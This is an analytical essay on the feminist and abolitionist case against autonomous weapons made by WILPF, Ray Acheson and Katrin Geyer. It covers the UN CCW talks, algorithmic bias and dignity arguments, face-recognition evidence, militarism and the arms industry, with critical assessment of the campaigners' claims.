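# The feminist and abolitionist case against autonomous weapons in the writing of Katrin Geyer and WILPF

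## Katrin Geyer, WILPF and the UN talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human decision. Campaigners call these weapons killer robots. States first debated them at the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva in May 2013, and since 2014 have held talks in the city under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), a feminist peace organisation founded in 1915, has followed those talks from the start and wants a treaty that prohibits the weapons. Katrin Geyer reported on UN arms talks for WILPF's disarmament programme, Reaching Critical Will, between 2019 and 2021. There is little known writing on autonomous weapons under Geyer's name, and most of WILPF's case comes from colleagues, above all the programme's director, Ray Acheson, or from the organisation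 as a whole.

Reaching Critical Will's *Preventing the development of autonomous weapon systems*, a web page from about 2020, explains that a person flies an armed drone by remote control, picks the target and chooses when to fire. With an autonomous weapon, the last human decision comes earlier, when someone switches it on or launches it. Software then compares sensor data with a target profile, the pattern of data that the weapon treats as a sign of a target, and the weapon attacks when it finds a match. Whoever launched it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when.

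Definitions of autonomous weapons differ in ways that matter for the argument over a ban. *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". This definition covers only how a weapon works, so it would include a ship's gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles. The Reaching Critical Will page instead describes weapons that "would function without meaningful human control". Meaningful human control requires a person to understand, limit and answer for each use of force, so this definition already includes the objection to the weapons. Someone who uses the ICRC's definition can share WILPF's fears and still think some autonomous weapons acceptable. There are many borderline cases to disagree about, as the Reaching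 Critical Will page lists more than 380 partly autonomous systems in use or under development in at least 12 countries.

### The convention and its consensus rule

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The treaty has protocols on particular weapons, including incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and a ban on autonomous weapons would be another, according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*. In 2016 the treaty's members set up a Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes the group as open-ended, which means any member state can take part. The "experts" are in practice national delegations, and the ICRC and campaign groups also attend and speak.

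The group and the members' annual meetings both decide by consensus, which here means that nobody objects. A single government can block a decision or a phrase in a report, even if every other government would accept it. Acheson (2019), in *CCW Report, Vol. 7, No. 7*, calls this an absolute veto for every state and describes its effect on the group's August 2019 session. Most delegations supported some wording on human control, but the United States, France, Russia and the United Kingdom objected to the term, and the final report used "consideration of the human element" instead.

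Acheson's second complaint is that a warning about gender and racial bias in algorithms disappeared from the draft conclusions at the same session, though no state had opposed it. Ireland and South Africa asked why and, according to Acheson, got no real reply. Yet when Russia asked for changes to every paragraph, the organisers put the text on a screen and tracked each proposal. If that is right, the chair was accommodating the military powers before they had to block anything, but one campaigner's account of one meeting is not enough to establish a pattern. The complaint about the veto is stronger because it follows from the procedure itself. Acheson (2019) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 7, No. 8* that three months later states left incendiary weapons off the CCW's agenda for 2020 because two countries publicly opposed the item. Neither editorial discusses a possible benefit of consensus,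 which is that the governments building the weapons have to accept the text, whereas they may not accept a treaty made without them.

The talks have moved slowly, and the rule accounts for much of that. After informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, the Group of Governmental Experts first met in November 2017. It agreed ten guiding principles in 2018 and an eleventh in 2019. In November 2019 the CCW's annual meeting gave the group ten days in 2020 and ten to twenty in 2021 to work on "aspects of the normative and operational framework", a phrase that did not commit states to a treaty or any other specific outcome. *Report on Activities* (Wareham and Kantack, 2020), the campaign's own account of that meeting, lists 30 states that wanted a ban, out of 93 that had spoken on the subject since 2013. China was on the list, but it wanted to ban only use, not development. About a dozen states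 opposed any new law. So the large majority that Acheson describes supported human control, while about a third of the states that had taken a public position backed outright prohibition.

When the pandemic struck, the group called off its June 2020 session, met in September and postponed the next round, according to Reaching Critical Will's *2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. Russia did not attend the September meeting, which was partly online, and later insisted that it had "no official status". Human Rights Watch's *Areas of Alignment* (2021) reports that this dispute helped to delay the CCW's annual meeting, and that states did not agree on a programme for 2021 until April of that year. The group held three formal sessions between August and December 2021. According to the Arms Control Association, the group made significant progress on the outline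 of a ban, but Russia and other opponents kept it from submitting a report. The CCW's Review Conference that December simply renewed the group.

Under a later three-year mandate, the group had to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". Laura Varella, Reaching Critical Will's coordinator and the writer of much of its recent coverage, quotes that wording in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 1* (2025) and notes that the deadline was the 2026 Review Conference. The group met twice in 2025, in March and September. In *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 2* (2025), Varella writes that the March session felt "a bit more hopeful" than earlier ones, largely because delegations discussed human control in detail. The chair's draft now included the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which restored, with a qualifier, the words that four governments had kept out of the August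 2019 report. In May 2025 states also held informal consultations under the UN General Assembly, outside the CCW. The group's mandate ended in September 2026 with what Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls a significantly watered-down final report.

### WILPF, the campaign and the *CCW Report*

WILPF presents its opposition to autonomous weapons as part of a long history of protest against new weapons. In its statement to the first CCW expert meeting, in May 2014, it recalled the women who came together during the First World War to protest against killing with the new technology of the day, and named tanks, machine guns and chemical weapons. Tanks, however, reached the battlefield only in 1916, a year after WILPF was founded. Felicity Ruby founded Reaching Critical Will in 1999, and for years it dealt mainly with nuclear weapons,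 as Acheson told the interviewer Michal Onderco. It later took on the arms trade, explosive weapons and autonomous weapons.

WILPF was also a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that started in April 2013 and is now called Stop Killer Robots. Reaching Critical Will had a seat on its steering committee. According to an early profile of one of its leading figures, the Nobel Women's Initiative's *Meet Jody Williams, Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, the coalition had 54 member organisations in 25 countries, including Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and WILPF. By October 2025 it had more than 270 in over 70 countries, according to its statement at the General Assembly (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

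A coalition of that size does not share all of WILPF's views. WILPF says that it opposes all war and violence, but a group can support a treaty on one kind of weapon without being pacifist. In its 2025 statement, the coalition also asks for a treaty "to prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons, while WILPF (2025), in its statement at the May consultations, calls for one that prohibits their development and use. Neither one's texts should therefore be read as a full statement of the other's position.

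Reaching Critical Will's main publication on the talks is the *CCW Report*, published during and around the meetings. It gives outsiders a useful record of who said what, and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* relies on it in some places for states' positions, alongside the UN's audio recordings. The *CCW Report* is also openly a campaigning paper. Acheson's August 2019 editorial reports which words were dropped from the final text and, in the same passage, refers to "pro-killer robot governments".

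Readers therefore have to separate Acheson's reporting from the explanation. France and the United States rejected the term "human control", and Acheson infers that they did so in order to go on developing the weapons undisturbed. Acheson offers some evidence for this, such as a British call, a week before the session, for proposals on autonomous military systems able to work in challenging environments. But a government could also resist new language because it thinks the present law is enough, which is the reason Wareham and Kantack record for Russia and the United States, and both motives may be at work. Acheson can be scrupulous about facts. When states negotiated the final report of November 2019 behind closed doors, Acheson warned readers that the account might contain errors and told them to check it against the official text.

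Some of the writing in the *CCW Report* comes from outside WILPF. Wareham (2019), in *CCW Report, Vol. 7, No. 5*, and Moyes (2021), in *CCW Report, Vol. 9, No. 2*, wrote their editorials for the campaign. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 1* (2017), from the group's first session, includes a notice that the views in it are not necessarily WILPF's.

### What Geyer signed

Geyer first appears in the record of these talks in November 2019, when the delegation list that Wareham and Kantack printed for the CCW's annual meeting of 13–15 November named her and Sylvie Ndongmo for WILPF. A few days later Geyer, "of Reaching Critical Will, WILPF", wrote a report on other talks in Geneva, about a political declaration on the use of explosive weapons in towns and cities. The latest dated text with her name, *Report on the March 2021 consultations on a political declaration* (Rafferty,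 Acheson and Geyer 2021), is on the same subject. These records span about sixteen months, but her work with WILPF may well have lasted longer, since neither the delegation list nor the bylines give a job title or a starting date. By January 2026 Reaching Critical Will's *Staff* page listed Acheson, Varella and the programme's manager, Emma Bjertén, but not Geyer, though it may never have listed her.

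Geyer's only known signed text on autonomous weapons, written with Acheson, is *Urgency of dealing with autonomous weapons is highlighted in Germany's online forum* (Geyer and Acheson, 2020), dated 6 April 2020. It covers a two-day online meeting that the German government held to keep discussion going early in the pandemic. More than 300 people from 70 countries had registered. Nearly all of the text records the sessions speaker by speaker, and it sets out the American and British case against new law at about the same length as the campaign's case for a treaty.

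The authors make their own argument in one paragraph at the end, followed by a quotation from the campaign. Responding to a British official who had called autonomous weapons "more conceptual" than real, they argue that the weapons are already in development, that states should learn from experience with armed drones and nuclear weapons, and that there is still time to prohibit autonomous weapons before they do harm. This is a reasonable argument for acting early, but the paragraph names no weapon under development, so a reader who doubted the premise would need evidence from elsewhere.

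The feminist criticism in this text is about who gets to speak. Geyer and Acheson object to an all-male session, which they call a "man panel", and complain that it kept to narrow legal and technical questions and ignored existing concerns about removing human control. They also note how few women spoke on the first day. They do not discuss patriarchy, militarism or how a weapon might sort people by sex or race. Those arguments are central to WILPF's position, but we can't attribute them to Geyer from this text.

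Geyer's one known solo report, on explosive weapons, is similarly restrained. It sorts the 36 interventions at the meeting by topic, attributes each view to the delegations that held it, and quotes Israel's objections directly. The 2021 report, *Report on the March 2021 consultations on a political declaration*, has an editorial with a clear line of argument, but only Acheson signed the editorial (Acheson, 2021). Geyer may also have written some of the articles that accompany the editorial in full editions of the *CCW Report*, or pieces for the *First Committee Monitor*, Reaching Critical Will's paper on the General Assembly's disarmament committee. Reaching Critical Will lists eight WILPF statements to the CCW, but none can be linked to Geyer, because the list names no speakers and the statements run from May 2014 to March 2019, before Geyer's first documented appearance.

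Acheson's signed work contains far more of the case. It includes the editorials, the activிst handbook *A WILPF Guide to Killer Robots* (2020), and two papers from the same year, *Autonomous Weapons and Patriarchy* and *Autonomous Weapons and Gender-Based Violence*. A later WILPF submission on military AI credits both papers to Acheson. WILPF's position as an organisation is in its statements and its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General. A British member, Taniel Yusef, contributed to that submission, according to WILPF UK's *Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024). "Digital dehumanisation", the reduction of people to data on which a machine then acts, is the campaign's term and does not appear in the text that Geyer signed.

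## People as data: dehumanisation, gender and race in target profiles

Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022), by Catherine Connolly, applies the term "digital dehumanisation" to exam grades, loan refusals and welfare checks as well as to weapons. Connolly grants that turning information about people into data is not always a problem. Weapons are the extreme case because they injure and kill, and death, unlike a bad bail decision, is irreversible.

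WILPF and its allies draw two objections from this idea. The bias argument is that a weapon's mistakes will harm some groups more than others. The dignity argument is that killing a person because of a data match is wrong even when the match is correct. Campaign texts often treat the two as one argument, although a reply that refutes one may not refute the other.

### From sensor reading to attack

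Developers make many of the important choices long before anyone launches the weapon. They choose the sensors, such as a camera, a heat sensor or a pressure sensor, and build the target profile. Acheson (2025) writes in *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General's Report on Artificial Intelligence* that a profile for people could use infrared emissions, body shape or biometric information. If the software learns from examples, developers also need past data in which somebody has labelled the fighters and the civilians. They also set a threshold for how close a match has to be. Once someone has activated the weapon, it attacks whenever a match passes that threshold.

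Assumptions about people can enter at each of these points, even if nobody writes "male" or "dark-skinned" into the profile. Skin colour can matter as early as when the camera takes the picture. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the results page of a face-recognition test run by the US standards institute, explains that poor lighting of dark-skinned people makes software more likely to miss a true match. It attributes false matches partly to training data that includes too few people from a group. *Does Military AI Have Gender?* (Chandler, 2021), a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), notes that more than half the pictures in ImageNet, a huge public collection used to train image software, came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and less than 3% from China and India.

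Sex and age can enter a target profile through the labels. Most combatants in military records are men, so software that learns from those records may treat being male as a sign of a fighter. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) adds that a weapon that kept learning in the field could strengthen this association, because most of the fighters it encountered would be male. The report also describes how disability could cause errors. A cane held close to the body may resemble a gun, a person with Parkinson's disease may move in ways the software does not expect, and a deaf person may not obey a spoken command.

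These are all accidents, but WILPF's *Submission to the UN Secretary-General's Report on Autonomous Weapon Systems* warns that a government could also deliberately base a target profile on sex, race or sexual orientation. An audit that looked only for errors would miss this, because the weapon would be hitting the people its owners meant it to hit.

### The bias argument and the dignity argument

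A hypothetical example helps to separate the two objections. Suppose a weapon searches an area with 10,000 men, of whom 100 are fighters. It detects 95% of the fighters and wrongly flags 5% of the civilians, so it flags 95 fighters and 495 of the 9,900 civilians. Although the error rate sounds low, about five in six of the men it flags are civilians, because civilians outnumber fighters by 99 to one. Now suppose the weapon searches a second group with the same numbers of fighters and civilians, but the software works less well on their faces or the way they move. At an error rate of 10%, it flags 990 civilians, so a civilian in this group runs twice the risk through no fault of his own.

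| Case | Civilians wrongly flagged | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 5% | 95 | 495 | 84% |
| Second group | 10% | 95 | 990 | 91% |
| Either group, with better data | 0.1% | 95 | about 10 | 9% |
| Either group, with a perfect system | 0% | 100 | 0 | 0% |

Early British police trials of face recognition in crowds show that the problem of rare targets is real. *The impact of gender and race bias in AI*, a post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reports that on average 95% of the matches were wrong. The police were looking for a few wanted people among thousands of others, much as an autonomous weapon might search a town for fighters.

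Better data can answer the bias argument, at least in principle. If developers cut the error rate to 0.1% for both groups, the weapon would wrongly flag about ten civilians in each, and a perfect system would flag none. The dignity argument would still hold, because it also applies to each of the 100 fighters whom the perfect system correctly identifies.

Human Rights Watch gives the fullest reasoning for this objection. It argues that every person has inherent worth, so anyone who kills must be able to understand the value of a life and weigh it at the time. A machine cannot do this. Its developers could, but they wrote the software with a class of shapes or faces in mind, not the person who would eventually match it, so nobody considers that person's life before the weapon kills them. Human Rights Watch accepts that its objection would therefore remain even if the weapons made no mistakes.

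This standard seems to condemn a good deal of ordinary warfare. A gun crew that shells a set of coordinates does not weigh the life of each soldier there. Christof Heyns, the UN investigator who brought autonomous weapons before the Human Rights Council in 2013, limited his complaint about losing a moment of deliberation to "those cases where it may be feasible". WILPF can accept the wider conclusion because it opposes all war, but Human Rights Watch needs a reason to treat shelling differently from autonomous weapons. It could answer that the gun crew's commander chose the place and the moment, but an officer who releases an autonomous weapon over one trench for ten minutes does the same. The dignity argument is therefore much more persuasive against a weapon that searches for people over a wide area for days than against one that a commander confines to a small area for a short time.

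Geyer and Acheson record objections about human dignity and algorithmic bias as other people's views, but do not set out the case about target profiles themselves. Heiko Maas, then Germany's foreign minister, told the German online forum that letting machines decide over life and death undermines human dignity. The Belgian delegate, Murielle Marchand, was open to a new guiding principle on bias in algorithms. Geyer and Acheson's 2020 report also criticised an all-male panel for its narrow legal and technical focus.

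### Evidence from face recognition, drone strikes and Gaza

The evidence that campaigners offer for the bias argument comes from police software, drones with human pilots and a system that drew up lists of targets for people to approve. None of it comes from a test of a fully autonomous weapon. The closest thing to a case from the field is a UN panel's 2021 report, cited by Stop Killer Robots, that the Turkish Kargu-2 drone had been used in Libya and programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. The report does not measure errors by demographic group.

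The study campaigners cite most often is *Gender Shades*, published by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru in 2018. They tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, using pictures of parliamentarians from three African and three northern European countries. The error rate never exceeded 0.8% for light-skinned men but ranged from 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women. The result was important, but the programs are long out of date, and guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising an individual, let alone telling a fighter from a civilian.

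A newer British test is more troubling because it examined software that police were using to compare a suspect's picture with the custody photographs in the police national database. The National Physical Laboratory ran the test, and the results came out in December 2025. The key measure was the false positive rate, which is how often a search for someone who is not in the database still returns a match. At a lower setting of the match threshold, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, it was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. Figures broken down only by race do not show this difference between Black men and Black women, which is good evidence for WILPF's insistence on looking at race and sex together.

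The same software can behave very differently at another setting. A 2023 test of a different system, used by London's Metropolitan Police, showed a significant racial imbalance as testers lowered the threshold, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. Better software also exists. The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, according to a second report in the AI Incident Database, and planned to test it early the next year, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. NIST had already found in 2019 that the most even-handed algorithms for searching a database were also among the most accurate. Large gaps therefore persisted for years in a working police tool even though engineers knew how to make them much smaller.

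The evidence from drone strikes concerns the use of sex as a sign of guilt. In May 2012 the *New York Times* reported that the US government counted every man of military age killed in a strike zone as a combatant, unless intelligence after his death proved him innocent. *Sex and Drone Strikes* (Acheson, Moyes and Nash, 2014) also reports the official replies. A presidential aide called the description a "wild oversimplification", and a 2013 policy document denied that all such men near a target were deemed combatants. The newspaper had described how officials counted the dead, and Acheson, Moyes and Nash accept that they do not know whether being male also helped to select targets. They cite a list of 701 people killed by drones in Pakistan whom researchers had identified by August 2014, of whom 579 (83%) were male. This figure can't show whether sex was used to select targets, since most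 fighters are men and a scrupulous campaign would also kill mostly men.

Their main objection is that even if most men in a district were militants, it would be wrong to target a man for a characteristic he cannot control, because every man there would lose his protection as a civilian. The law of war presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. They call the practice gender-based violence in the sense that the attacker uses sex as a proxy for being a militant, not that sex is the motive for the attack. This objection applies equally to a human sniper who follows the same rule.

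The link between drones and autonomous weapons is the "signature strike", an attack on people whose names the attacker does not know but whose behaviour fits a pattern. Acheson, Moyes and Nash say most American strikes were reportedly of this kind. In such a strike, a pattern of data already serves as a target profile, though a person still has to act on it. Acheson expects autonomous weapons to turn these patterns into code.

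In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported that Lavender, an Israeli system, had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. According to Acheson's summary of the investigation, the only human supervision was a check that the target was male, which one source said took about 20 seconds. The Israeli army denied this, telling the press that it did not use artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict who was one, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its analysts examined each target independently.

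If the press report is right, the check could catch the software's mistakes about women but none of its mistakes about men. WILPF told the UN consultations of May 2025 that this was gender-based violence. Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, however, since people approved the targets. The reporting describes a failure of human judgment when a computer supplied names in large numbers, which challenges the view that a human decision is enough to make an attack acceptable.

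### Would machines do better than soldiers?

Geyer and Acheson report that at the 2020 German forum, Amanda Wall of the US State Department argued that autonomous weapons would be better than human soldiers in some respects. Karl Chang of the Defense Department warned against stigmatising a technology that could protect civilians. The argument is serious because soldiers are biased too, and get frightened, exhausted and vengeful. A machine has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire until the evidence improves. Engineers can also run the same software on a million test images and count the errors for each group, which no army can do with its soldiers. They can then apply a correction to every copy.

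Suppose, in the constructed example, that soldiers in the same two areas would wrongly pick out 12% of the civilians in each group, or 1,188 people per group. The machine wrongly flags 495 civilians in one group and 990 in the other. It is more biased than the soldiers, who treat the groups alike, but it is safer for both groups. Someone who objects to the machine only because it is biased would have to explain why civilians should prefer the soldiers.

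Institutions also know how to work on bias. UNIDIR (2024) recommends audits of military AI, data sets that represent women and men properly, training for the people who design and use the weapons, and a gender review as part of the legal review of each new weapon. Chandler thinks such methods can overcome some of the limitations, but she also wants moratoriums or bans on military AI that could continue or worsen gender-based harm.

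The feminist answers mostly dispute the terms of this comparison. WILPF's most important objection is that the number of attacks will rise. Its 2024 submission argues that weapons which cost their user little and put none of the user's soldiers at risk will lead to more killing, which fits its wider view of militarism. A large enough increase would cancel the machine's advantage. An army that used the machine to search three areas, when it would have sent soldiers into only one, would flag 1,485 civilians at the lower error rate, compared with the soldiers' 1,188. No one knows how much more force autonomous weapons would bring, and WILPF offers the history of armed drones only as a guide.

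Another answer is that armies will struggle to test for bias in war. Laboratory researchers know who is in each photograph. After an air strike somebody has to establish who the dead were, and Acheson, Moyes and Nash point out that an army which assumes men are militants when it selects targets may assume it again when it counts bodies, which would keep the errors out of the record. Chandler also gives a reason to doubt laboratory scores. Image-recognition software that was 97% accurate on ImageNet fell to between 50% and 55% when researchers in 2019 tried it on objects lying on their sides or in cluttered rooms. Software has improved a great deal since then, but recognising objects is also much harder in a war zone than in a cluttered room.

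More data may not always reduce errors. Human Rights Watch cites one scholar's test of a model that wrongly predicted that a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair would move forwards. Extra data only made the model more confident in this prediction. Even where more data would reduce errors, Human Rights Watch warns that gathering it could mean more surveillance of the groups those errors harm.

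The people in charge may not want the fairer system, and British police offer the best evidence of this. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces knew of the bias and successfully pressed to keep using the system, because a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. They preferred to flag more people and accept the extra errors. Acheson adds that in 2025 the US standards institute dropped "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of scientists working with its AI safety body. These cases undermine the assumption that an army will fix a bias once someone has measured it, though they do not prove that an army would behave in the same way. WILPF goes too far when it says, in a statement to a conference that Austria hosted, that autonomous weapons will "inevitably" harm people on the basis of their identities.

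The campaigners are less convincing when they contrast the machine with a humane soldier. Human Rights Watch argues that human operators can learn to check their prejudices and can answer for them, and Acheson argues that a soldier may feel mercy and hold back. Both are true of some soldiers. But people also defer to software, in Gaza and elsewhere. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests that had followed false matches in the United States by March 2026. In one case, police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Some claim that robots, unlike soldiers, would not rape, and WILPF replies that a government could program them to do so. This reply accounts for commanders who order sexual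 violence but not for soldiers who commit it without orders.

The dignity argument does not depend on these disputes about error rates. But if autonomous weapons did turn out to kill fewer civilians, banning them for the sake of dignity would mean that some people died who would otherwise have lived. Campaigners rarely address this trade-off directly, because they do not believe the weapons will be that accurate. Anyone who fully holds the dignity argument has to accept the trade-off and oppose weapons that target people, however well they work.

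## Militarism, the arms industry and the abolitionist aim

WILPF would reject even a perfectly accurate autonomous weapon, partly because it regards these weapons as a product of militarism. Militarism here means the belief that armed force brings security, and the institutions and spending that rest on that belief. In 2024 WILPF told a conference hosted by Austria that autonomous weapons are "not just material technologies" and that people need to understand them in this wider setting. On this view, accuracy and legality matter less than what armies, police forces and companies will do with the weapons.

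Very little of this argument appears in the texts that Geyer signed. In their 2020 report, Geyer and Acheson appeal to experience with armed drones and nuclear weapons but do not say which lessons to draw. They also mention the growing use of surveillance technology on populations during the pandemic. Nine days later, Acheson alone published an article on the related risk of relying on technology against the coronavirus. When a speaker from Airbus described a combat air system planned for about 2040, Geyer and Acheson summarised the talk without commenting on arms profits.

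### From drone strikes to policing

WILPF's 2024 submission argues that autonomous weapons "further abstract violence from human beings", a process that armed drones had already begun. In the April 2025 submission on military AI, Acheson argues that drones made war less risky for their users, because operators sit thousands of miles away and face no immediate retaliation. A government that would refuse a raid because it expected to lose fifty soldiers might approve the same raid if it expected to lose fifty machines, though the people near the target would be in just as much danger. Varella (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Being Weaponised*, adds that war would seem less politically risky. Greater accuracy could make this problem worse, since a government could promise voters few deaths on either side.

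Acheson thinks the effect is strongest when the other side has no equivalent systems. That fits American drone strikes in Pakistan much better than a war between two armies with drones. Even in Pakistan, it is hard to know how many strikes added to the violence and how many replaced bombing raids or ground operations that might have killed more people.

Acheson also expects the harm to fall on people with less power, with rich countries using the technology against poor ones and the rich within a country using it against their own poor. This is plausible for many wars, but Acheson goes too far in writing that countries of the Global South are not the ones developing or using AI weapons, because the same submission describes an Indian partnership with the United States to build AI-enabled drones.

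Acheson also expects the technology to spread between armies, police forces and border agencies. In *What we mean when we talk about abolition*, Acheson points out that US police have received military equipment through a federal programme for decades. The American company Anduril moved in the other direction. According to the writer Michael Klare, whom Acheson cites, it started with border security contracts in 2017 and later won contracts for attack drones. These examples show that equipment and suppliers move easily between war and policing. But WILPF's police and border cases mostly concern surveillance and prediction, so the spread of weapons that fire by themselves is still a forecast.

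Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International, a guest on the WILPF podcast that Varella describes, argues that accuracy would not solve the problem. A police force could use a system that is 99.9% accurate mostly against Black and Brown communities. The system would rarely misidentify anyone, but it would make unequal policing more effective. Mexico raised a related concern about war when it warned at the UN in 2025 that arguments about efficiency encourage "more efficient militarization" instead of the prevention of conflict, as Acheson (2025) reports in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 5*. Whether these arguments persuade depends largely on one's view of the institution using the tool, since someone who believes that an army is fighting a just war will want it to be more effective.

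### Companies and public money

In the Wilson Center's *Interview with Ray Acheson* (2023), Acheson says that since 1915 WILPF has seen private profit from weapons as the biggest impediment to peace. The 2025 submission applies this view to technology companies. The UN had asked for views on military AI other than autonomous weapons, so much of Acheson's evidence concerns cloud computing, surveillance and targeting software.

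Acheson writes that Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, won about $28 billion from military budgets between 2018 and 2022, the sum of separate amounts of $13.5 billion, $10.2 billion and $4.3 billion. The source is a report by the research group Tech Inquiry, but its title also refers to intelligence agencies and law enforcement, and it came out in September 2022, before the period had ended. Government agencies also buy ordinary computing services from these companies, so the total is a poor measure of spending on weapons. Acheson also cites nearly $100 billion of venture capital for military technology start-ups from 2021 to 2023. This figure comes from Brown University's Costs of War project, which likewise counted a much wider field than autonomous weapons.

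In January 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Anduril planned a $1 billion factory in Ohio. Anduril said the factory could eventually make tens of thousands of autonomous systems and weapons a year. France is also putting public money into military AI. Its military AI agency, founded in 2024, has an annual budget of €300 million and works with the French company Mistral.

Some of the submission's other claims need correcting. It calls Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt "Michael", though its footnote gives the right name. More seriously, it says that the International Court of Justice ruled that Israel "is plausibly committing genocide". The court's order of January 2024 found that Palestinians had a plausible right to protection from genocide, and did not decide whether Israel was violating that right. The submission also cites a 2024 report that AI was worse than humans at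 summarising information, which is now badly out of date. Acheson's argument doesn't need the claim that AI works poorly, which is hard to reconcile with the submission's warning about a "perfect killing machine".

A dispute in early 2026 tests the argument about profit. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that the US Department of War pressed the AI company Anthropic to change its terms of use, which prohibited mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Anthropic refused, and the government designated it a "supply chain risk". A few hours later, its competitor OpenAI announced an agreement with the department. Under the contract wording Varella quotes, OpenAI's system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The department writes its own policy, so this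 clause may add little to existing limits.

Acheson wrote in 2025 that these companies seemed willing to cross any line while their shareholders profited. Anthropic did refuse to cross one, although Varella reports that the US military kept using its model, Claude, in the war on Iran. The pressure in this case came from a government. Varella (2025), in *AWS Diplomacy Report, Vol. 2, No. 1*, offers a better explanation than profit alone, which is that companies want to sell the weapons and governments want to buy them because they are in an arms race. Taking away the profits would leave the governments' motive in place. Norinco, a Chinese arms maker that Acheson also criticises, is state-owned.

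### Masculinity and "serious" security talk

WILPF offers a feminist explanation of why states want such weapons and why advocates of disarmament struggle to be heard. Acheson sets it out in the essay *Feminist and Queer Perspectives on the Violence of Weaponised Security*, written for the Center for War Studies, which draws on research about nuclear weapons. Carol Cohn began studying the language of nuclear strategists in 1984. With Sara Ruddick and Felicity Ruby, Cohn showed how people associate disarmament with femininity, weakness and irrationality, and nuclear weapons with strength and reason. Claire Duncanson and Catherine Eschle add that nuclear weapons fit two masculine roles, the man who dominates others and the man who protects his own.

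Acheson (2018), in *Presentation on gender, weapons, and power*, argues that gender norms influence what people can say in disarmament talks and what seems credible. A diplomat who talks about deterrence may seem realistic, while one who talks about the dead may seem naive or emotional. Supporters of autonomous weapons likewise present a machine's lack of emotion as an advantage, and Acheson replies that people need emotion to make moral judgments.

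*A 'Male' Future?* (2018), a study of texts by participants in the Geneva talks, offers some evidence of such language. It found that arguments against a ban applied gender stereotypes to the weapons and portrayed the nation willing to use them as a male protector. The study does not show whether this imagery changed any government's position.

Acheson's claim is about a culture, so it would hold whatever the gender of the engineers and officials. Geyer and Acheson's complaint about an all-male panel in 2020 was more limited, and more women on the panel would have answered much of it, but not Acheson's wider criticism. That criticism is also harder to test, because a woman who supports the weapons can count as another product of the same culture. And even if ideas of masculinity make weapons attractive to a defence minister, the minister may still be right that a neighbour is about to invade.

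### Abolition and humanitarian disarmament

Acheson's aim is to end the institutions that use organised violence. The essay on abolition is part of a series that WILPF collected in an e-book, announced in *New ePub Released* (2020). It covers police, prisons, borders and armed forces as well as nuclear weapons, because Acheson thinks they all use violence to maintain inequality. Abolition means disarming, defunding and finally disbanding these institutions. Acheson quotes the activist Angela Davis, who says that abolition is "not primarily a negative strategy". It also means building replacements, such as community responses to harm, and spending on housing, health care and education to remove some of the causes of violence.

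The argument against reform relies on an analogy with slavery. American abolitionists did not ask for slavery to become more humane, and Acheson thinks campaigners should treat militarism the same way. The analogy holds only if armed force, like slavery, is wrong in itself, and defenders of armies deny that it is. The example is also awkward for a pacifist, because slavery in the United States ended through a civil war.

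Humanitarian disarmament has the narrower aim of limiting or banning particular weapons because of what they do to people, and its supporters can accept that states will keep armies. Human Rights Watch (2026), for example, urged states to adopt a draft text that combined prohibitions with regulations. Acheson (2025), by contrast, calls governance "insufficient" in *Stopping Autonomous Violence at the UN and Beyond* and wants to prohibit autonomous weapons and all military and police use of AI. That would include software for planning supplies as well as software for choosing targets.

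WILPF also works for partial measures. Acheson said in the Wilson Center interview that Reaching Critical Will helped get a binding provision on gender-based violence into the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates the arms trade without ending it. In a March 2026 article, Varella calls for negotiations on a treaty "prohibiting and regulating" autonomous weapons. An abolitionist can support such a treaty as a step toward abolition, provided it does not make the remaining weapons look acceptable.

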